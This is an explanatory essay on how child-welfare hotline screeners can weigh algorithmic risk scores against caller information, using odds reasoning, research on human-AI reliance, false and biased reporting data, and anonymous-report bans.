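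Sometimes a screener doesn't know how good the score is, for instance because the tool is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out a cautious strategy for this case. The screener first makes an estimate and considers what prediction they would expect from the AI given that estimate. They then move their estimate slightly up or down if the AI's actual prediction is higher or lower than expected, and leave it unchanged if the two match. This improves accuracy on average as long as the AI's predictions have some minimum known relation to the truth and the screener and the AI don't tend to make the same errors. If they do, the improvement is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough, or the screener bad enough, to make up for the shared errors.

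Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of large language models and found that their errors tended to coincide. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it. Screeners and scores may share errors too. For example, a thick file may raise both the score and the screener's estimate of danger when it mainly reflects how often the authorities have looked at a family.

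### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl mostly argued for trusting formulas, but he also gave the best-known argument for overriding one. He imagined that an actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but that this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Recht (2025) retells the case in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* and notes that the broken leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero.

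Under the odds rule, the table gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out. If broken legs are 1,000 times as common on the Fridays when he stays home as on those when he goes out, learning that he has a broken leg lowers the odds to below 1 to 100. Even a well-made table can miss this, because broken legs are so rare that the Fridays used to build it may not have included one. An observer can still be confident, because everybody knows how a broken leg affects a person's plans, and anyone can check whether the leg is broken.

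Meehl accepted that experts may notice unusual things, but he did not conclude that they should trust their sense of the exceptional case. Once an expert turns what they notice into a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially". That check has to include every time an expert thought they saw a broken leg, not just the memorable times they were right.

Suppose that the professor breaks his leg on one of 500 Fridays, and an observer who notices corrects the table's prediction for that day. The observer also overrides the table on 25 other Fridays because the professor seems tired or the film has poor reviews, but neither affects whether he goes. The table would have been right on about 22 or 23 of those 25 Fridays, so the observer is right on only two or three. Overall, the observer's overrides gain one correct prediction and lose about 20.

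In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded from the research of the time that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions to it, and that their mistaken corrections outnumbered their sound ones. They thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

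The wider record also favours formulas. Recht describes a review from 2000 of 136 comparisons between human experts and mechanical rules. The rules were clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. But Meehl asked how experts and formulas compare when both have the same data. A hotline screener has information from the call that the tool lacks, so these results are weaker grounds for deferring to a child-welfare score than for letting a formula combine a fixed set of test results.

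Recht also objects that judging predictions by average accuracy decides the contest in favor of statistical rules in advance. If the future resembles the past, the rule with the best past average will tend to do best on average again, and a rule chosen that way is statistical by construction. This is a fair point about what the contests prove, but it doesn't give a screener a reason to override more often. An agency that handles thousands of reports has to care how its overrides turn out overall, even if it also has to give each family a decision that fits its circumstances.

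Among the cases from Allegheny and Douglas County, the jailed father who had no contact with his child comes closest to a broken leg. If his record raised the score, his absence removes the reason for the high score, and staff can verify where he is. The Douglas County parents who had reportedly been sober for two weeks are a much weaker case. Two weeks of sobriety may be somewhat more common in families where no harm will follow, but many parents relapse after that long, and the agency had only the informant's word that these parents were sober.

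Under the odds rule, a fact can justify an override without being as decisive as a broken leg. When the score is near the threshold, a ratio of 1/3 is enough. But acting on every modest ratio works only if staff estimate ratios well, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl give reason to doubt that they do. Until an agency has counted how often its workers' reasons for overriding prove right, it makes sense to require a stronger reason than the odds rule does, especially when staff could find a similar reason in almost any file.

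### Relying the wrong amount or on the wrong cases

Dawes, Faust and Meehl objected that people override scores too often, but staff can also override at the right rate and pick the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure these two errors separately.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is accepting an AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. The problem is that, by this definition, the same group of people can seem to rely on an AI both too little and too much. If the group does worse than the AI would have done alone, it apparently should have followed the AI more often. Yet most of the group's mistakes may have come from accepting bad recommendations, which counts as overreliance.

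Guo and colleagues instead look at the cases where a person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation differ, and ask how often the person goes with the AI. They compare the person's results with three reference points:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies: always following the AI, or always following the person's own first judgement.
- The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and always picks the better bet.
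- The third reference point is the same ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but free to choose the cases.

The gap between the benchmark and the restricted ideal is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the restricted ideal and the real person is what they call discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI's judgment is better from those where the person's is. (Discrimination here does not mean unfair treatment.) They express both losses as shares of the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

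For example, a screener might disagree with a tool on 100 reports. On the information available, the tool is the better guide in 60 of them and the screener in 40. Always following the tool gives 60 good choices, which is the baseline, while an ideal decision-maker would make 100. The real screener follows the tool 70 times, 50 of them correctly, and overrides it 30 times, 20 of them correctly, which gives 70 good choices. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the tool 70 times would follow it in all 60 cases where it was the better guide and in ten where it wasn't, and so would make 90 good choices.

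Of the 40 good choices that the screener and the tool could together have added to the baseline, the screener achieved ten. The screener lost another ten by following the tool too often and 20 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling this screener to override more often would address only the smaller loss. If 40 of an office's 100 flags are wrong and staff override 40 at random, they override at the right rate, and their entire loss is discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases.

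Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers led people to rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, because people couldn't tell which ones it would get right. Warning them to trust the AI less would not have addressed this main problem.

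Another reanalysis covers an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right overall level of reliance than those who saw it from the start, but they were slightly worse at picking the cases in which to follow it. If that holds for hotlines, Douglas County's practice of deciding first would keep teams from relying too heavily on the score but would not help them recognize when it is wrong.

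The size of the discrimination losses in these reanalyses is uncertain because the benchmark is hard to calculate. When almost every case is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, so an "ideal" decision-maker fitted to those data in effect knows the answers beforehand. Guo and colleagues reported results from this generous benchmark, and their conclusions held under a stricter version that groups similar cases.

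*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the calculation also needs independent human and AI decisions on a representative set of cases. Douglas County's teams decide before they see the score, so they routinely produce this data. In Allegheny, screeners run the tool before they make a recommendation, so the county's records don't show what they would have decided without it.

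### Accurate scores for the wrong purpose

So far, H has stood for the outcome the screener cares about, but a tool may accurately predict a different one. For example, the Allegheny supervisor who objected to high scores for truant teenagers was asking about present danger, while the tool predicted later removal. The score is then only one piece of evidence about the danger, and a screener can't simply start from its odds.

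*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) discusses a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. A nurse who gave a Black patient priority over a white patient with the same score could have been right, even though the algorithm had predicted both patients' costs correctly.

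Past decisions can also distort a score. Imagine 100 families with identical records, 40 of which would come to harm if left alone. The agency investigated 80 of them and arranged services, which cut their risk to 10%, and left the other 20 alone. Eight families in each group came to harm. A model trained on all 100 estimates their risk at 16%, which matches what happened. But a screener deciding whether to close the next such report needs to know the risk without an investigation, which is 40%. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency. A tool that ignores it tends to screen out the families whom intervention helps most.

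One remedy is to train the model only on reports that the agency screened out. This works if, among families with the same records, the decision to screen out had nothing to do with how they would have fared without an investigation. Screeners break that condition whenever they make good use of what they hear on the phone. If they screen out families with alarming records only after a caller gives convincing evidence of safety, those families will be safer than their records suggest. A model trained on their reports will understate the danger to other families with the same records. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) raise the same difficulty in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, noting that the usual corrections for such gaps in the data assume that people see nothing relevant that the model lacks.

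Even a perfect estimate of a family's risk would not show how much an investigation would reduce it. A visit might lower one family's risk only from 30% to 28%, because the agency already has a caseworker in the home, and lower another's from 12% to 4%. The second family would gain four times as much from a visit, despite its lower initial risk. So a screener can reasonably close a high-scoring report when an investigator looked into the same allegation last week.

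The 10% threshold in the worked example is right only if an investigation always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a quarter of the harm on average, and a missed case is still nine times as bad as a needless visit, then visiting a family in danger prevents 2.25 times as much harm as a needless visit causes. The odds of danger must then exceed 1 to 2.25, which raises the threshold to about 31%. The report that rose from 4% to 20% would no longer qualify for a visit.

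Screeners should be careful about closing a report on the grounds that a visit wouldn't help. That reason is easy to give but hard to test, since nobody can observe what a visit would have achieved if none took place. It is strongest when the screener can point to something specific, such as an investigation last week or services the family already receives. Some agencies may also want to prioritize the people in the greatest danger even when others would benefit more, and they can't settle that choice by calculating risk.

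### When language models read the case notes

The division between what a tool has used and what only the staff know can change. Meehl assumed that a human observer might have to turn a patient's behaviour into data before a formula could use it. Language models can now process long written records, and Recht observes that the range of material that counts as machine-readable keeps growing.

Child-welfare agencies keep extensive case notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes the notes of a Canadian agency, where caseworkers record their discussions, the services they deliver and their observations of the family. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used a language model, run on local machines for privacy, to judge whether such notes documented progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. Neither project produced a hotline score, but a tool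 that processed notes like these might detect that a father had moved out or that a mother had finished treatment. Zhang and Coston mention related work on housing, in which training a language model on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve predictions of where people would be placed.

Once a tool makes good use of a fact in the case notes, the likelihood ratio of that fact among cases with the same score moves towards 1, so the fact adds less information. If a screener used to be right to lower a score because the father had left, doing so now would count his departure twice. In Amin and colleagues' model, a better AI system with the same sources has roughly the same overlap with human knowledge, but access to a new kind of source can change the overlap. If staff also read the new source, as they do case notes, the overlap will probably grow.

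The overlap would also be harder for staff to see. With Allegheny's list of inputs, someone can check whether the tool counts a prison sentence from ten years ago. With free text, the tool might have used any statement in the file, given it little weight or misread it. The notes also contain caseworkers' opinions. If a worker once described a mother as evasive and a model learned to associate that word with higher risk, the next screener could mistake a high score for independent support for the same impression.

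Some information would still be unavailable to the tool. The Canadian notes come from families with open cases, so a family that has never been reported would have none. A grandmother who moved in last week will not appear in the data until somebody records the move. A tool could read the screener's own write-up of a call, but its score would then be a less independent check on the screener. Anything the screener noticed but left out of the write-up would still be known only to them.

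More text would not make a model predict the right outcome, either. Zhang and Coston tested how 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic choose the outcome when they write code for a prediction tool. In the child-welfare task, the models received a description of synthetic hotline records, not case notes, and had to write code to predict which children would be reported again. The right target was the risk if the agency screened the report out, but the basic request did not state this.

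None of the 169 usable responses from the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with the effect of past decisions. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 34 of 150 responses, or 23%. In another 86, they mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code, though most of those responses warned the user. Given a plain description of how screening affects outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions, the newer models dealt with the problem in nearly 100% of responses and the older ones in 51%.

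An agency that knows about the problem can therefore get suitable code by describing its situation, but it still has to check whether the method fits its records. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train only on screened-out reports, all 150 child-welfare responses did so. Only 54 named any of the method's assumptions, one of which is that staff had not relied on relevant information missing from the data.

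## Reports shaped by self-interest or cultural misunderstanding

Some of what a screening tool counts exists only because someone chose to call a hotline. Past reports raise the Allegheny score, so a parent who keeps calling can raise it even when nothing changes for the child. Counting reports is reasonable because they predict removal on average, but the count doesn't distinguish between callers.

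In the first version of the tool, repeated calls could change the displayed score without changing the predicted risk of removal. The software showed staff the higher of two scores, one from a model that predicted removal and one from a since-abandoned model that predicted further reports. A child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for further reports therefore appeared as a 15. When the Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the model of further reports added nothing useful to the removal model.

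### Three calls about one family

Suppose a family's other records imply a 5% risk of serious harm, or odds of 1 to 19. A teacher, a neighbour and a nurse who don't know each other then call the hotline. If each would call in 30% of cases where a child is in danger and 10% of cases where no child is, each call multiplies the odds by 3. Together the calls multiply them by 27, and the risk rises to 59%.

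Suppose that a father in a custody fight makes all three calls. He would call in 90% of cases if the children were in danger and in 80% if they weren't. His first call has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and raises the risk to 5.6%. The next two add almost nothing, because a man who calls once to win a court case will probably call again. Even if each call were independent evidence, five of them would raise the risk only to 8.7%. His silence would be more informative. It would halve the odds of danger, because he stays silent in 10% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones.

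A tool that only counts reports can't distinguish these two families. If the agency sees equal numbers of each kind of family, a calibrated tool gives both a risk of about 32%. A screener who learns that the father made all three calls should lower the estimate to 5.6%, and one who learns that three strangers made them should raise it to 59%. The father's calls provide very little evidence either way, so the lower figure mostly reflects the 5% risk from the other records and doesn't show that his children are safe.

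Reports from different callers can also come from a single source. Trocmé and Bala (2005) point out in *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate* that a professional may report in good faith a story that someone else invented. If a father calls the hotline and also tells his story to a teacher and a nurse, the hotline may receive three reports that all rest on his word.

### What a biased caller can still convey

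Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such messages convey more when the speaker and the listener want similar things. If the speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is, the listener learns nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course). A father who wants investigators sent to his former wife's home whether or not the children are safe is in that position, and a screener who knew this would decide as if the father had not called.

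Most callers' interests are closer to the agency's. Suppose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the agency wants its response to match the danger, and a worried grandmother wants a response 0.1 higher. If the agency believed any exact figure she gave, she would add 0.1 to the truth. The agency would learn to subtract it, and she would have to add more. Under Wolitzky's equations for this case, she can credibly convey at most whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The agency responds with 0.15 if she reports that it is below and 0.65 if she reports that it is above. At a danger of exactly 0.3 she would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to misreport. If she wanted a response only 0.01 higher than the danger, she could convey seven levels of danger, and if she wanted one 0.25 or more higher, she could convey nothing.

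Even a caller who cares only about getting a visit may be truthful about some things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who cares only about making a sale but knows which of two goods is better. By saying which, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A hostile parent may similarly have reason to lead with whichever complaint investigators are most likely to confirm. But the seller does equally well by praising either good, so a small private motive could determine which one the seller praises, and Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust.

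These results hold only for claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to evidence that a speaker can withhold but not fake. A screener can move a call closer to the evidence end by asking for details that someone else could confirm, such as which days the child missed school or which doctor saw the bruise.

Computer scientists call a related problem, in which people try to influence a formula, strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other can change their own data at some expense or loss to themselves. A school might favour children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads, and will do so whenever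 the books cost less than a place at the school is worth to them. The number of books then stops predicting much. The paper's remedy is to design the rule around the expense or loss each change would involve. A spammer can't easily remove the link to malware from a message, for instance, because the message is far less useful without it.

A hotline differs from this game because the person who changes the data is not the person the tool scores. The mother is investigated after the father makes a call that takes him a few minutes. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) let one person's manipulation affect others, but each person in their model still alters only their own data. By Hardt and colleagues' reasoning, the number of calls alone is a poor input for a family in a feud, because a call takes so little effort. A doctor's finding is harder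 to produce, since the father would have to persuade or deceive a doctor.

Keeping the formula secret offers little protection. Hardt and colleagues warn that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people will try to influence a classifier even when they don't know what it is. Even without knowing that a score exists, the father could think that a fifth call might work after four have failed.

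An agency could instead require more reports before giving them much weight. But Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that making a rule more conservative to resist gaming helps the institution and harms the people it classifies. At a hotline, some of those harmed would be children whose only witness calls once.

### How often people invent reports

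Trocmé and Bala analysed 7,672 investigations from a national Canadian survey conducted in late 1998. Investigating workers judged that 4% of the reports were intentionally false. They could not substantiate another 31% but thought these were made in good faith. The rates varied widely depending on who had called.

| Source of the report | Investigations | Substantiated | Judged intentionally false | Effect on the odds of substantiation |
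|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 862 | 60% | 1% | × 1.8 |
| The child | 166 | 54% | 4% | × 1.4 |
| Custodial parent | 513 | 47% | 2% | × 1.0 |
| School | 1,680 | 44% | 1% | × 0.9 |
| Relative, neighbour or acquaintance | 1,253 | 40% | 8% | × 0.8 |
| Noncustodial parent | 313 | 33% | 15% | × 0.6 |
| Anonymous caller | 265 | 16% | 25% | × 0.2 |

The last column divides the odds of substantiation for each source by the odds for all sources together. This gives a rough likelihood ratio for the caller's identity, but a screener shouldn't simply multiply a score by it, because different callers report different problems and the column does not compare families with equal scores. Still, a noncustodial parent's report was more than twice as likely to be substantiated as to be judged a fabrication, so the caller's being a noncustodial parent justifies some doubt but is a weak reason to close a report.

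These figures depend on workers' unverified opinions about what callers intended. The survey also excluded reports that hotline staff had screened out, and the share of fabricated reports among those could be quite different. Trocmé and Bala report that in 2002 the five American states that kept track classed only 0.02% of investigations as intentionally false. The 200-fold gap between the Canadian and American rates probably reflects what agencies chose to record rather than a difference in callers' honesty.

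Custody disputes have a reputation for producing false reports, and older surveys partly support it. Later figures come from *Managing Child Abuse Allegations Within Context of High Conflict Family Court Disputes* (2023), which summarises the 2003 national survey, and from two Ontario reports, *Child Custody/Access Disputes in Child Maltreatment-Related Investigations in Ontario in 2018* (Black, Fallon and colleagues, 2023) and *Child Custody Disputes in Child Maltreatment-Related Investigations in Ontario in 2023* (Black, Lefebvre and Fallon, 2025).

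| Survey | Judged fabricated: dispute / no dispute | Substantiated: dispute / no dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1998 | 12% / 3% | 40% / 47% |
| Canada, 2003 | 13% / 4% | 45% / 49% |
| Ontario, 2018 | 4% / 5% | 52% / 39% |
| Ontario, 2023 | 6% / 6% | 49% / 44% |

A custody dispute lowered the odds of substantiation by about 30% in 1998 but raised them by about 30% in Ontario in 2023. A screener who gave less weight to reports from separating parents because of the older figures would have adjusted in the wrong direction in the later period.

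It is unclear how much behaviour changed. Ontario's own figure for fabrication in disputes was 14% in 2013, and Black and colleagues urge caution in comparing surveys because definitions and practice change. In 2018 workers could not say whether the report was fabricated in 9% of dispute cases, compared with 4% of the others, so some of the earlier gap in fabrication rates may have been recorded as unknown intent. The unknown category could hide less of a gap in 2023. Even if every report in it that year was a fabrication, the rates would be about 8% with a dispute and 6% without.

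The Ontario surveys recorded whether a custody case was before a court or pending, but not whether one parent had called repeatedly. The Allegheny screeners who discounted "retaliation reports" were responding to repeated calls. These may well be a better sign of a worthless report than a custody dispute, which isn't a sign of one by itself.

### Judging whether a caller is lying

A screener may not be able to tell a malicious caller from an honest one by listening. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

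An impression that somebody is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If 12 of 100 reports from custody disputes were invented, as in the 1998 survey, a screener with average skill would suspect about 40 of the callers. Only about six of them would be lying, and the screener would miss the other six liars. People detected lies somewhat better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, which is mildly encouraging for telephone work. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, as a parent terrified for a child does.

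A caller with a selfish motive may still be telling the truth. A father may call because he wants to win custody and also be right that his former wife leaves a toddler alone at night. The 5.6% estimate in the example assumed that his call was the only evidence. If he names a neighbour who found the toddler in the street, and the neighbour confirms it, the screener has evidence that doesn't depend on his honesty.

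Deliberately false reports are also only a small part of what goes wrong in custody cases. *Sexual Abuse Allegations and Parental Separation* (Bala, Mitnick and colleagues, 2007) concludes that unfounded allegations of sexual abuse after a separation usually come from distrust or misunderstanding. For example, a parent who already distrusts the other may call the hotline when a child returns from a weekend visit with a rash. This parent isn't lying, so the screener learns more by asking what the parent saw and what they inferred from it.

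Some callers have reason to say too little. In Ontario in 2023, a child's exposure to violence between partners was the main concern in 28% of the investigations that involved a custody dispute. A woman who has left a violent man can look just like a feuding parent in the records, with a court case, a history of calls and an angry former partner who also calls about her. She may also play down what he did because she fears that he will find out or that the agency will blame her for not leaving sooner. The screener should read a mild account from such a caller as a sign of something worse, which is the opposite of the adjustment for a hostile caller.

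Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show how an authority can make reports from frightened witnesses less informative by adding accusations together. In their model, a person has two chances to commit an offence, each in front of a different witness. A witness who accuses the person risks retaliation, especially if the accusation fails. The judge convicts if it is likely enough that the person committed at least one offence. If the penalty is severe, the judge ends up convicting only when both witnesses accuse the person, so an offender can stay safe by offending only once. A witness who sees an offence therefore has reason to think the other saw nothing and won't back her up, which makes her more likely to stay silent. When the judge considers each accusation separately, the reports become highly informative.

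The mechanism still suggests a drawback of relying on the number of reports, even though a hotline isn't a criminal court and neglectful parents don't usually plan who will see them. If people learn that one call rarely leads to a visit but several do, a frightened witness who expects to be the only caller has less reason to take the risk, while a feuding parent can call again.

### Sincere callers who misread a family

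A caller may accurately describe what they saw but misunderstand what it means. In 1997 a Danish mother, Anette Sørensen, left her baby in a pram outside a Manhattan restaurant while she ate, as parents in Copenhagen often do. The police arrested her, and the city kept the child in foster care for several days. Some Vietnamese families treat a fever by rubbing the skin with the edge of a coin, which leaves long red marks. *Pseudobattering in Vietnamese Children* (Yeatman et al., 1976) described children whose marks looked like the results of a beating.

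The odds rule shows how much such knowledge can matter. In an invented example, a school nurse sees long parallel marks on a child's back. Suppose 20% of beaten children have such marks at some point, but only 0.5% of other children do. The likelihood ratio is 40, which raises the risk that the child has been beaten from 1% to 29%. In a community where coin rubbing is common, perhaps 10% of unharmed children have the marks. The ratio there is 2, so a report from an equally honest and observant nurse raises the risk only to 2%.

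Several sincere callers can make the same mistake. If a teacher, a nurse and a coach all think that the marks come from a belt, their three reports add about as little independent evidence as the father's three calls. The screener may well share their assumption and take her own alarm at the description as confirmation, when she is misreading the marks in the same way. Training screeners to spot bad motives doesn't help here, because the callers are sincere.

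Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny staff wanted more context for allegations of conflict between parents and children than for allegations of drug use by a caregiver, partly because culture affects how an outsider sees a family argument. The tool gives them little help in judging these reports, since it receives the same broad category, "Parent/Child Conflict", whether the caller heard a threat or only a loud conversation in a language they don't speak.

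An interpreter can find out what the parent said in the loud conversation, but should not be a relative or anyone else with a stake in the answer. The screener also needs someone who knows the practice and can say whether it leaves marks of that shape in that place. A second source is most useful when it could plausibly disagree with the first. Another teacher at the same school will probably repeat the mistake, while a doctor who has treated many Vietnamese children might correct it. Allegheny supervisors can send a report back to the screener for more information, so some of this checking can happen before anyone visits the family.

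A cultural explanation can also be wrong. A parent who has beaten a child may say that the marks came from coin rubbing, and a screener anxious not to seem prejudiced may accept this too easily. A customary practice can also hurt a child. If coin rubbing is common in a community, the marks are weaker evidence of a beating, but the practice doesn't explain a broken arm.

If callers misread some communities more often than others, their mistakes will build up in the records and affect the scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that incoming reports are the most racially disproportionate step in its process, though it did not say how much of this comes from misunderstanding. In its hospital check on the second version of the tool, among non-Black children, the odds of a later visit for an injury were 1.89 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals.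 Among Black children, they were only 1.41 times as high.

That is what one would expect if reports about Black families carried less information about danger, but the gap in injuries is only weak evidence that families were misread. The county also tested whether the score predicted cancer, which it should not, because maltreatment doesn't cause cancer. Yet among non-Black children, the odds of a later visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral. Something other than maltreatment, perhaps a difference in which families use the hospital, must affect these comparisons.

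### Requiring callers to give their names

Some American states have tried to improve the reports themselves by banning anonymous calls. New York's governor signed the Anti-Harassment in Reporting Act on December 19, 2025, according to *Family Civil Rights Bill Signed Into Law* by Brisport (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor. The act requires callers to the state hotline to give their name and contact information, which the state keeps confidential, according to Albany Law School. NYU Law's *Family Defense Clinic achieves legislative reform of child abuse reporting* counts New York as the second state to ban anonymous reports, after Texas, while Newsday counts it as the third. Newsday's count may include a state that only restricts such reports, since Gothamist's *Should NY ban anonymous child abuse reports?* (2025) refers to states that "ban or curtail" them.

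The case for the law is that anonymous callers risk almost nothing by lying, while named callers can be traced and false reporting is a crime. The state bar association, NYSBA (2026), supported the bill because investigations based on false reports harm families, particularly Black and brown ones. According to the Legal Aid Society's *Statement on the Legislature Transmitting the Anti-Harassment in Reporting Act* (2025), more than 4,000 children were investigated after anonymous reports in 2023.

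Supporters sometimes overstate how many callers are malicious. According to Newsday, they argue that more than half of all abuse reports are frivolous. More than half of American investigations do end without substantiation, but the Canadian workers thought most unsubstantiated reports were sincere. Supporters also argue that people in custody battles use anonymous calls against each other. The 1998 survey included 86 false reports with a known source and a known custody dispute. Only three were anonymous, while noncustodial parents made 37 under their own names. The true number of anonymous reports may be higher, because an anonymous caller can hide the dispute. Still, many feuding parents evidently don't mind giving their names, and the only deterrent the law offers them is the risk of prosecution.

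Opponents of the law quoted by amNewYork fear that people afraid of retribution will stop reporting abuse. Confidentiality is supposed to reassure them, but a violent man may guess who called if only one neighbour could have heard the screaming. The law improves the information reaching the hotline if it deters more of those who would call regardless of the truth than of those who call because a child is in danger.

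How much an agency loses by refusing anonymous calls depends on how many of them are well founded. Gallo (2026), in *Ban on anonymous child abuse reports is civil rights win, advocates say*, cites federal data in which 96% of anonymous reports were unsubstantiated. The remaining 4% is below the 10% threshold from the earlier example, where a missed case was nine times as bad as a needless investigation, while the Canadian figure of 16% is above it. By this crude measure, the benefit of investigating every anonymous report outweighed the harm only in the Canadian data. Both figures exclude real dangers that investigators could not prove, which favours keeping anonymous calls. However, a ban does not lose every anonymous caller's report, because some will give their names when the law requires it.

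Hotline staff who know callers' names can also distinguish five reports by one father from reports by five different people, and could give their screening tool the number of different callers instead of the number of calls. They could also notice when several people who don't know each other are worried about the same child. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, lists a failure to link repeated reports among the common criticisms of that state's intake process. If staff judge each call separately, they may dismiss a teacher's report in March, a neighbour's in May and a nurse's in June, although the three together would have justified a visit.

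## Laboratory experiments on weighing a score against one's own knowledge

A screener who has linked three reports about the same child still has to weigh them against a score, and she seldom finds out whether she weighed them well. In a laboratory, researchers can use cases with known answers, decide which facts the algorithm gets and which only the person gets, and see what people would have answered without advice.

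### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who sometimes have private information, meaning anything useful for a prediction that the person knows and the algorithm does not take into account. They suspected that people combine the algorithm's prediction with their own in the same proportion every time:

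final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and someone with a w of 0.5 always settles halfway between the two predictions. The paper calls this use of a fixed weight "naive advice weighting" because w stays the same whether or not the person has information that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a shop manager has to predict next week's sales of umbrellas and sunscreen. The sales history supports a forecast of 100 of each, which is what an algorithm predicts. The manager reads the history too optimistically and would guess 110 of each. But the manager also knows about a promotion that isn't in the algorithm's data and will sell another 40 bottles of sunscreen, so the manager guesses 150 for sunscreen.

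| | Algorithm | Manager's own guess | Final prediction (w = 0.5) | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas (no private information) | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 |
| Sunscreen (promotion) | 100 | 150 | 125 | 140 |

The manager relies on the algorithm too little for umbrellas and too much for sunscreen, despite having the same attitude toward it in both cases. Telling the manager to trust the algorithm more would reduce the first error but increase the second. With a w of 0.8, the umbrella prediction improves to 102 but the sunscreen prediction drops to 110. The manager would do better to start from the algorithm's prediction each time and adjust only for the private information, adding 40 for sunscreen and nothing for umbrellas. The odds rule for risk scores works the same way, except that it multiplies instead of adding.

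In the paper's first experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products online and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight. They stayed too close to them when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from them when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Hotline staff don't fit the formula exactly, because the weight they gave the tool varied. In both Allegheny and Douglas County, they largely ignored middling scores and paid more attention to extreme ones. The weight should also have depended on what they had learned from the caller, but it didn't.

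### Telling people what the algorithm leaves out

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which variables the algorithm used, and their prediction error fell by 25%. This helped even when participants couldn't see how the algorithm turned the variables into a prediction. In the 2022 working paper, describing the algorithm's training data did not help. A plausible reason is that a manager who reads a list of variables can see that promotions are not on it, while a description of old sales records may leave that unclear.

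To stop people from averaging at all, a third experiment encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%. A manager who followed this advice would estimate how many extra bottles the promotion will sell and would never use the over-optimistic guess of 110.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) explains why the narrower question works better when an algorithm uses the person's answer to make the final prediction. People are inconsistent, so a full forecast contains random errors from reading the sales history as well as from judging the promotion. Suppose the manager is typically off by 10 units on the history and by 5 on the promotion. If these errors are unrelated, the full forecast is typically off by about 11 units (√(10² + 5²)), while an estimate of the promotion's effect is typically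 off by only 5.

The advantage of asking only about private information disappears if the manager is perfectly consistent, because an algorithm can learn a constant mistake and subtract it. The advantage also shrinks as the private information gets harder to judge. If the manager is typically off by 20 on the promotion, the full forecast is off by about 22 and the narrower answer by 20, so the narrower question barely helps. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. A screener who has to decide whether a divorcing father is telling the truth also has private information that is hard to judge, so asking only about that information may help less at a hotline than in a shop.

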